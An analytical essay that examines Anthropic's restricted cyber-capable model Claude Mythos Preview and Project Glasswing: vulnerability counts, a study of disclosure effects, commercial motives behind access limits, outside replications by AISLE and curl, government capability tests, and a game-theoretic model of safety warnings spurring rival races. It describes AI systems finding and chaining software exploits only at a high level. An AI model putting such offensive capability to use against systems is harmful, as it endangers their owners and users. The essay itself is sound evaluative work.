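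Outsiders also can't tell how many of the 129,000 the partners have fixed. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that flaws which Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own software and quietly patches never appear in Anthropic's public records. Some partners have published good results. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), cites Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

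For open-source software, outsiders can follow the flaws further. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
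| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model finds, before anyone checks it. The 629 patches are under 2% of the candidates but 12% of the 5,087 reports. The 12% figure is fairer to maintainers, because they can't patch flaws that nobody has reported to them. It will rise as they work through recent reports.

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code. The firms also concentrated on findings that looked serious, so the other 31,590 candidates may contain a higher share of false alarms.

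Mythos Preview's severity ratings were less reliable than its findings. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that it rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (91%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62%) to deserve the rating.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a worse experience. By early November he had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. This is one project, but the difference between a 6% false-alarm rate and a 56% one matters to a volunteer who has to read every report.

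Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has followed these numbers since April and thinks the results fall well short of the publicity. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. By November, the number of candidates had grown by almost 12,000, but the ledger listed only 15 more fixed flaws, for a total of 217.

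I would not take 217 as the number of flaws fixed, since the dashboard lists 629. Details of a flaw become public in the ledger only gradually, which may explain the difference. Garrity's point about duplicates is better supported. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and 1,654 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company found that many of its reported findings duplicated one another and stopped counting the duplicates, which lowered three of its published totals.

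The ledger makes it harder for Anthropic to claim a discovery after the fact. When the company records a flaw, it runs the details through a function that produces a short fingerprint, called a hash, and publishes only the hash. Once the details are safe to publish, Anthropic releases them, and anyone can run them through the same function and check that the hash matches. If Anthropic had changed the description, the hashes would differ. But the hash cannot show that the flaw was serious. The "date committed" beside it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date of the hash.

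Even an accurate count of the flaws found and fixed would be a poor measure of risk on its own. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and its maker finds and fixes 100. If a criminal is equally likely to find any of the original 1,000, there is a 10% chance that the one they find has already been fixed. If the program had only 200 flaws originally, the chance would be 50%. Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so the same 100 repairs could be a small improvement or a very large one.

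Anthropic (2026) was fairly candid about Glasswing's results when it announced free scans for open-source projects in October, writing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### Mosk's comparison with firms that had no access

Only some firms received Mythos Preview in April, so Mosk could compare them with firms that did not. The comparison used 176,384 entries in the CVE register, published between January 2024 and October 2026, and 720 more flaws from a Chinese national database. The firms with access were the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from all its models, so none of these could have joined later.

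The study compares growth rates over the six months before and after April. If a firm with access went from 30 disclosed flaws a month to 72, a factor of 2.4, while Chinese firms' disclosures grew by a factor of 1.2, the estimated effect of access would be a doubling. The method assumes that without Glasswing both groups would have grown at the same rate. The two groups had not been diverging in the months before, and the effect disappeared when Mosk repeated the analysis with the launch date set a year earlier.

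Firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 extra flaws a month for a firm that had been disclosing 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level.

The extra flaws were also of many kinds. The number of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as the booking program's failure to check who owns an appointment, roughly doubled too. Crash-based tests like CyberGym miss these flaws.

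The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Chinese firms in the study disclosed an average of 0.6 flaws a month before the launch, so they were very different from Microsoft or Google. They also work under Chinese disclosure rules, although Mosk found no sign that those rules changed around April. Adding Russian firms made no difference, but they contributed only ten flaws.

The rise was only about 40% when measured against 26 large firms outside China, and the evidence for it was weaker. That comparison ends in May because some of these firms may have joined Glasswing in June. The effect was still growing at that point. Measured against the Chinese firms, it was about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second. Some of the later growth may have come from newer public models, which American firms could use from June but Chinese firms could not.

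Another reason for caution about crediting Mythos Preview with the whole increase is that flaws found by the firms' own staff account for only about a third of it. The share is two fifths if uncredited flaws in a firm's own advisories also count as internal. Staff discoveries rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, which Mosk calls the most direct evidence that access produced new discoveries. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited flaw in 2024, and independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview. Perhaps they had started using public AI models.

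Established outside researchers behaved differently. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had found at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month.

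This could extend Glasswing's benefit to software the model never examined, since that software would get more human attention. But the fall is small, at about one fewer flaw in these firms' code every two years for the 981 researchers who had mainly worked on it. Part of the fall may continue a decline that began before the launch.

Repair did not slow down. Mosk ruled out a slowdown of more than about 13% using records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outsiders' reports to software makers. Versions of Linux also received fixes as quickly as before, a median of one day after disclosure.

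These records cover only flaws that firms had fixed or disclosed, and many more may still be waiting. Anthropic's partners found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. The study also can't show whether customers installed the fixes.

At first, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. This drop is the result most likely to appear in a headline, but the number of these flaws that attackers exploited did not change relative to the large firms outside China.

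Suppose a firm discloses 400 flaws a year and attackers exploit 6 of them, or 1.5%. With a better search tool it discloses 1,000, and attackers again exploit 6. The share has fallen to 0.6%, but its customers suffer just as many attacks. Mosk thinks this happened, and he calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". Attacks are so rare that the data can't rule out a moderate rise or fall in their number, though they can rule out a doubling.

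The unchanged number is still mildly good news, because these firms disclosed far more flaws without any visible rise in attacks. Mosk also notes that most of the zero-days attackers had used by September were probably developed before the launch, so any reduction might take longer to appear.

Anthropic chose large American firms whose software many others depend on as its partners. These firms may have had unusually good security teams or been about to spend more on security anyway. The study is therefore good evidence that such firms disclose more with a model like Mythos Preview, but weaker evidence of what a hospital or a volunteer project would do with one.

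### Defence or a premium product

The restriction can be seen as a way to use the risk finding for defence. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on open sale in April, criminals could have started using it on the same day as Microsoft. Instead, firms whose software runs on billions of machines had time to search their code for flaws first, with free credits. In exchange, Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, at least for a while.

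The less charitable reading is that Anthropic turned a warning into a premium product and gave it first to companies that were already powerful. The launch partners included security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose smaller rivals did not get the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of competitive advantage in security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also launch partners, and participants could buy Mythos Preview through each of their cloud services.

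Anthropic's rules on resale partly support this reading. Membership covers a company's own systems, and a security firm needs separate approval for each service it sells to customers. The firm can apply to offer work that its own staff carry out and review, or a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model, but not yet a product whose users can prompt the model themselves.

This has a good safety reason, because such a product could let unvetted people direct a less restricted model. But Anthropic also sells Claude Security, so when it decides which products may use its less restricted models, it is deciding for its competitors.

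The complaint about large customers was stronger in the spring than it is now. Since October, an independent bug hunter can apply for Defense Access and hope for an answer in two days. Red Team Access still excludes individuals, who make up a large part of the bug-bounty trade, and the paperwork is a bigger burden for a three-person firm than for a bank. Any serious vetting scheme would have to impose such burdens on somebody.

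Large organisations have a more lasting advantage in fixing flaws. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, while volunteers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them by late May. Anthropic explained that companies were fixing their own code, while volunteers were not paid to keep up. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

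Anthropic's spending did not match that diagnosis well. At the launch, it offered up to $100 million in model use and $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. Partners can use the model to find flaws and write patches, and the later fund is meant for repair. But usage credits get more people using Claude, and a maintainer who is short of time may need a paid colleague. If the aim was purely to reduce risk, I would have expected a larger share in cash.

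On the evidence so far, the restriction helped defenders, although nobody has shown that it reduced attacks. Its value depends on how long attackers remain behind. Mosk cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that two leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, most of the head start that Glasswing gave defenders in April would be gone by November. Vetting would then do less to keep such capabilities from criminals, and Anthropic's reasons for still requiring it would be harder to separate from its commercial interest.

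## When a warning also advertises the model

Anthropic's commercial interest was already an issue on April 7, 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A bank alarmed by the announcement also learned from it that Anthropic had the best tool for the problem.

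Anthropic stood to gain from the news, but that doesn't make it false. Anthropic made two claims that are easy to confuse. It said that AI could now find and exploit serious flaws cheaply and in large numbers, which every defender needed to know. It also said that Mythos Preview did this far better than other models, and this is the claim that helps Anthropic sell the model.

### What Anthropic could show in April

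The technical evidence came out the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Carlini, Cheng and others at Anthropic put a program and its source code in a sealed container, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it read and run the code. Each copy of the model focused on a different file so that the copies would not all find the same flaw. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

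Carlini and colleagues looked for zero-days because Mythos Preview had nearly saturated their existing tests, and because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. They described a few that the software's makers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an outsider crash the machine. Another was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a similar system. Mythos Preview found it and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of a server, with no human help after the first request.

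The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, a figure that would have worked well in an advertisement. But they pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and that all thousand runs together cost just under $20,000.

Given flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, Mythos Preview's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

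Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld most of the evidence and published hashes of some of its reports, as it later did for Glasswing. It promised to release each of those reports within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw. Withholding the details was responsible, but outsiders had to take the most striking claims on trust. For example, readers could not check any of the browser exploits, because the flaws they used had not yet been patched.

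By April, contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues said that if this rate held, they had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. By late May, reviewers had upheld only 62% of the model's high and critical ratings. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the April projection was probably too high.

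Carlini and colleagues also reported failures. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had not managed to exploit any of the kernel's flaws remotely, although it could turn an ordinary user's access into full control. It found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs separate but couldn't build a working exploit for it. In some browser cases, people worked with the model to make an attack more serious.

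Anthropic also published a 244-page model card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the company's first for a model it was not selling.

### The charge of marketing

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview. Altman had a commercial interest in saying so. OpenAI sold a competing security tool and had run its own trusted-access programme since February, so it stood to lose customers if they believed Anthropic. Five months later OpenAI issued a similar warning about its own model, Astra, after delaying some of the work on it.

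The argument doesn't depend on Altman. Anthropic had announced a danger that few outsiders could measure. Only Anthropic and its chosen partners could use the model, and the company had withheld most of the proof. The remedy it offered was access to the same model. If cheaper models that anyone could use could find the same flaws, the restriction protected nobody and the announcement mainly created demand.

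Outsiders could test that last point, and AISLE did so within days.

### Small models on the showcased flaws

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs flaws, and says that outsiders have validated more than 180 of its discoveries. It competes with Anthropic for this work. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports the results when AISLE gave the flaws Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models, many of them free to download.

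For the FreeBSD flaw, AISLE isolated the faulty function, told the models what it did and which input came from the network, and asked for a security assessment. All eight models found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model worked out the whole problem, another worked out part of it, and the other six missed important steps or declared the code safe.

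The result spread quickly. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overstated?* lists the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus among those who quoted it. But the small models had a much easier job than Mythos Preview because they didn't have to search the whole program. FreeBSD's kernel has roughly 35,000 files, and choosing the right function is a large part of finding a flaw. The small models had no tools, so they couldn't run the code to check a suspicion. Fort says they would do no better, and perhaps worse, if they had to search a whole program.

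A reader, Chase Brower, then found a worse problem. One of the models still reported a vulnerability when Brower gave it the repaired FreeBSD function. AISLE repeated this check with seven models, which reported a flaw in the safe code in 13 of 19 runs. Only one model was right every time. A model that calls everything vulnerable would also have passed the original test, so "eight out of eight" is much weaker evidence than it seemed. To his credit, Fort added these results to the article.

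His follow-up is more persuasive. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a program to a cheap model, asks for possible flaws, and has the model review its own findings several times. AISLE first tried it on the 1,653-line file that contained the known FreeBSD flaw. Six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file only once in 18. (Other false alarms in the same file didn't count.)

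AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel with OpenAI's smallest model and got hundreds of candidate bugs. It examined the 30 to 40 most promising with coding assistants. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one real bug, and the security team began investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years. The model fees for this scan and all the related experiments came to under $100.

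So finding old flaws in important software did not require Mythos Preview. The $100 excludes the time people spent sorting good candidates from bad ones, which increases with a cheap model's mistakes. A defender with a good review team might still prefer AISLE's method, and an attacker could use it too.

Neither article shows that small models can do what concerned Anthropic most. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in May that their greatest concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete attack. AISLE asked its models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which defences were missing. Some of the plans were plausible, but nobody ran them. Fort accepts that exploiting flaws may depend more on the strongest models, but argues that defenders need to do this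 less often than they need to find and repair flaws.

That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's claim to be far ahead at finding flaws, but a poor argument against restricting the model, because the restriction was mainly about exploits.

### What curl got from the model

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had no security model to sell. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he explains that he accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview and signed a contract, but then nothing happened for weeks. Eventually someone else ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report.

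The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts all four as false positives, which is slightly harsh given that one was a real bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, nearly all of them real. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing".

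New flaws were unusually hard to find in Curl because other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that AI could find, and an earlier tool has found 90 of them. A new model that finds five of the remaining ten will look weaker than the earlier tool, even if it would have found 95 of the original 100. Stenberg makes much the same point and adds that the model may be better on other projects.

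Buyers can still learn from the scan that a company already searching its code with good AI tools may gain little from paying for a better one, at least for finding flaws. Readers of Anthropic's announcement would not have expected this.

Stenberg thinks the danger is real. He says that current AI tools find far more flaws than older scanners, and that projects that don't use them leave some for attackers. By late May, he writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), curl was getting more than one security report a day, about twice the rate of 2025. The reports were much better than before, so he couldn't dismiss them. He was spending nearly all his working time on them, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

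Researchers using many different AI tools sent those reports, so his experience supports Anthropic's general warning about AI but gives little support to its claim about one model.

Stenberg has since finished judging the 45 reports that Anthropic's free scanning service sent him in November. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he accepts five as low-severity vulnerabilities and classes 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real defect, but most of those were wrong to call it a vulnerability.

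The same service found a high-severity flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg calls it one of the worst in curl for a long time. As far as he knows, Anthropic doesn't say which model the service uses, so neither the good result nor the bad ones can be attributed to Mythos Preview.

### Tests by the British and American governments

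Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

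These results are good evidence that Anthropic had not made the skill up, but weaker evidence of how the model would perform against a real bank. The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

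In May the institute published better scores for a newer version, which finished the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities. That is probably a misreading, because Epoch AI says that Glasswing partners had received the stronger version on April 7 and that some of the early tests used an older one. If so, the first government results understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic had warned about.

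The American results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models. Mosk, who cites both CAISI and OpenAI for the figures, gives these scores on ExploitBench, next to the averages from the test's public leaderboard:

| Model | Score given by Mosk | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 34.4% |
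| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | – |

Mythos Preview is clearly ahead in both columns, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is 16.5 points in one and 27.5 in the other. The harness or the number of attempts may explain why the two leads differ.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead. Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months respectively. Epoch AI had no suitable test for finding flaws and thought the size of the advance there was unclear. It noted that Glasswing had also brought a lot of new spending, which would lead to more flaws being found with any capable model.

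Anthropic's claim about exploits has therefore held up fairly well in outside testing. Its claim about discovery is true in that the model finds many flaws, but there is little evidence that other models couldn't have found most of them.

### What the warning cost

A company that doubts its own warning should be reluctant to lose money over it, so its willingness to do so is some evidence of sincerity. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model and gave away free usage, but the cost was limited. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, it launched Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as modestly better on cyber tests, along with Fable 5, the version for the public. The free usage also introduced some very large companies to the product.

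OpenAI's delay to Astra is harder to explain as marketing, because holding back training runs does not win customers. However, the Hugging Face break-in was also a reason for the delay.

### When a rival hears the warning too

Ding, an economist at Renmin University in Beijing, studies a different problem with such announcements. Even when a warning is completely true, a rival laboratory may realize that it is falling behind, and may then rush.

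In the model, a laboratory has tested its AI and found solid evidence of a danger. The laboratory is either advanced, with a lead that a rival could still close, or less advanced. It can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning proves the danger but doesn't show how advanced the laboratory is. Defenders respond by fixing the problem, while the rival decides whether to bring forward its next research investment.

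The values here are made up to show how the model works:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of laboratories with such evidence that are advanced | 0.6 |
| u | How likely it must be that the laboratory is advanced before speeding up pays for the rival | 0.4 |
| K_H | What an advanced laboratory loses if the rival speeds up | 2 |
| K_L | What a less advanced laboratory loses | 1 |
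| b | What a laboratory gains by warning, from better defences and any outside reward | 1.5 |
| C | The highest cost of preparing a warning, with every cost from 0 to C equally likely | 4 |

If q is no greater than u, the rival never speeds up. If q exceeds u, the probability that it speeds up after a warning is the smaller of 1 and b/b†, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

With these values, b† is 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2, or 2.8. The rival therefore speeds up after 54% of warnings (1.5/2.8).

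The rival speeds up after only some warnings because either fixed policy would give it a reason to switch. If it never sped up, advanced laboratories would warn as readily as the others, so 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and the rival would do better to chase them. If it always sped up, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 by warning and gain only 1.5, so it would keep quiet, and the rival would be chasing laboratories with no lead worth catching. At 54%, exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival does equally well either way.

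A laboratory warns if preparing the warning costs less than b minus its expected loss from the rival's response. Advanced laboratories expect to lose more, so their limit is lower, at 1.5 − 2 × 0.54, or about 0.43, compared with about 0.96 for the others. Since costs are spread evenly between 0 and 4, about 11% of advanced laboratories warn, compared with 24% of the others.

Now raise b to 1.9, perhaps because a warning brings more favourable publicity:

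| | b = 1.5 | b = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 11% | 14% |
| Other laboratories that warn | 24% | 31% |
| Warnings from advanced laboratories | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 54% | 68% |
| Warnings per 1,000 dangerous findings | 161 | 204 |
| Warnings that make the rival speed up | 86 | 138 |

Warnings become more common, and each is more likely to make the rival speed up. Someone who studied only the warnings would miss the faster race, because the warnings would be just as true as before and come from the same mix of laboratories.

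Ding's model makes the charge of marketing more precise. Suppose a laboratory gains nothing from a warning except a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. It will then warn only if the defenders' response lowers the risk by more than the rival's response raises it, so voluntary warnings reduce the risk overall. Outside rewards such as publicity remove that guarantee. A company might publish a true warning that wins customers even though the race it provokes does more harm than the patches prevent.

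Rewards can help, since laboratories may otherwise keep too quiet. In Ding's numerical example, warnings reduce the risk of an accident about twice as much with a modest reward as with none, but a very large reward makes them harmful. Adding a confidential channel to defenders helps much more. The chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning falls from 61% to 8%, because some advanced laboratories report privately instead.

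As Ding acknowledges, the real announcement differed from the model because Anthropic published its test scores along with the warning, so OpenAI did not have to guess how advanced Anthropic was. If the rival in the example knew for certain that the laboratory was advanced, it would always speed up, and the laboratory would lose 2 by warning and gain only 1.5, so it would stay silent. Anthropic issued the warning anyway, so in the model's terms it either expected a smaller loss or saw a larger gain. We can't tell from the model whether that gain was safer software or more business.

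The evidence that makes this kind of warning believable also makes it good advertising. Anthropic could have got the flaws patched by reporting them privately, without publishing any scores, but then nobody outside the company could have judged whether the model justified such unusual restrictions.

There is no proof that the announcement made OpenAI hurry. OpenAI expanded its trusted-access programme shortly afterwards, but the expansion mainly gives defenders more access, and Ding says nobody can tell from public records whether Anthropic affected OpenAI's release dates. But laboratories do respond to news of each other's progress. OpenAI has said it began working on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

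### How to read the next warning

Motives are hard to observe, so a reader will usually do better by checking the evidence, starting with what the model received, how many attempts it had and what they cost. Carlini and colleagues report all of this for the OpenBSD search in their Anthropic post. In the same post, they describe engineers with no security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. This may well be true, but they don't say how often such requests failed.

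Outside replication is stronger evidence when the tester has no stake in the result, and AISI comes closer to that than Anthropic or AISLE. It also matters whether the replication tested the same thing. AISLE's first experiment tested whether models could recognise a flaw in code that someone had already selected for them, but many readers took it as a refutation of the whole announcement.

Reported failures are informative if they would matter to a customer. A seller is more likely to lose a sale by admitting that its model couldn't break into Linux from outside than by admitting that it sometimes writes long reports. Later corrections are also informative, and both Anthropic and AISLE published results that weakened their original claims.

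The reader can judge a costly action by asking whether a company interested only in sales would have done the same. Such a company might well offer free credits to Microsoft and JPMorganChase, but it would be less likely to stop training its next model.

Finally, a warning should be useful to people who never buy the product. AISI followed its results with advice to install security updates promptly, control access, and keep proper logs, all of which the dental clinics could do without an Anthropic account.
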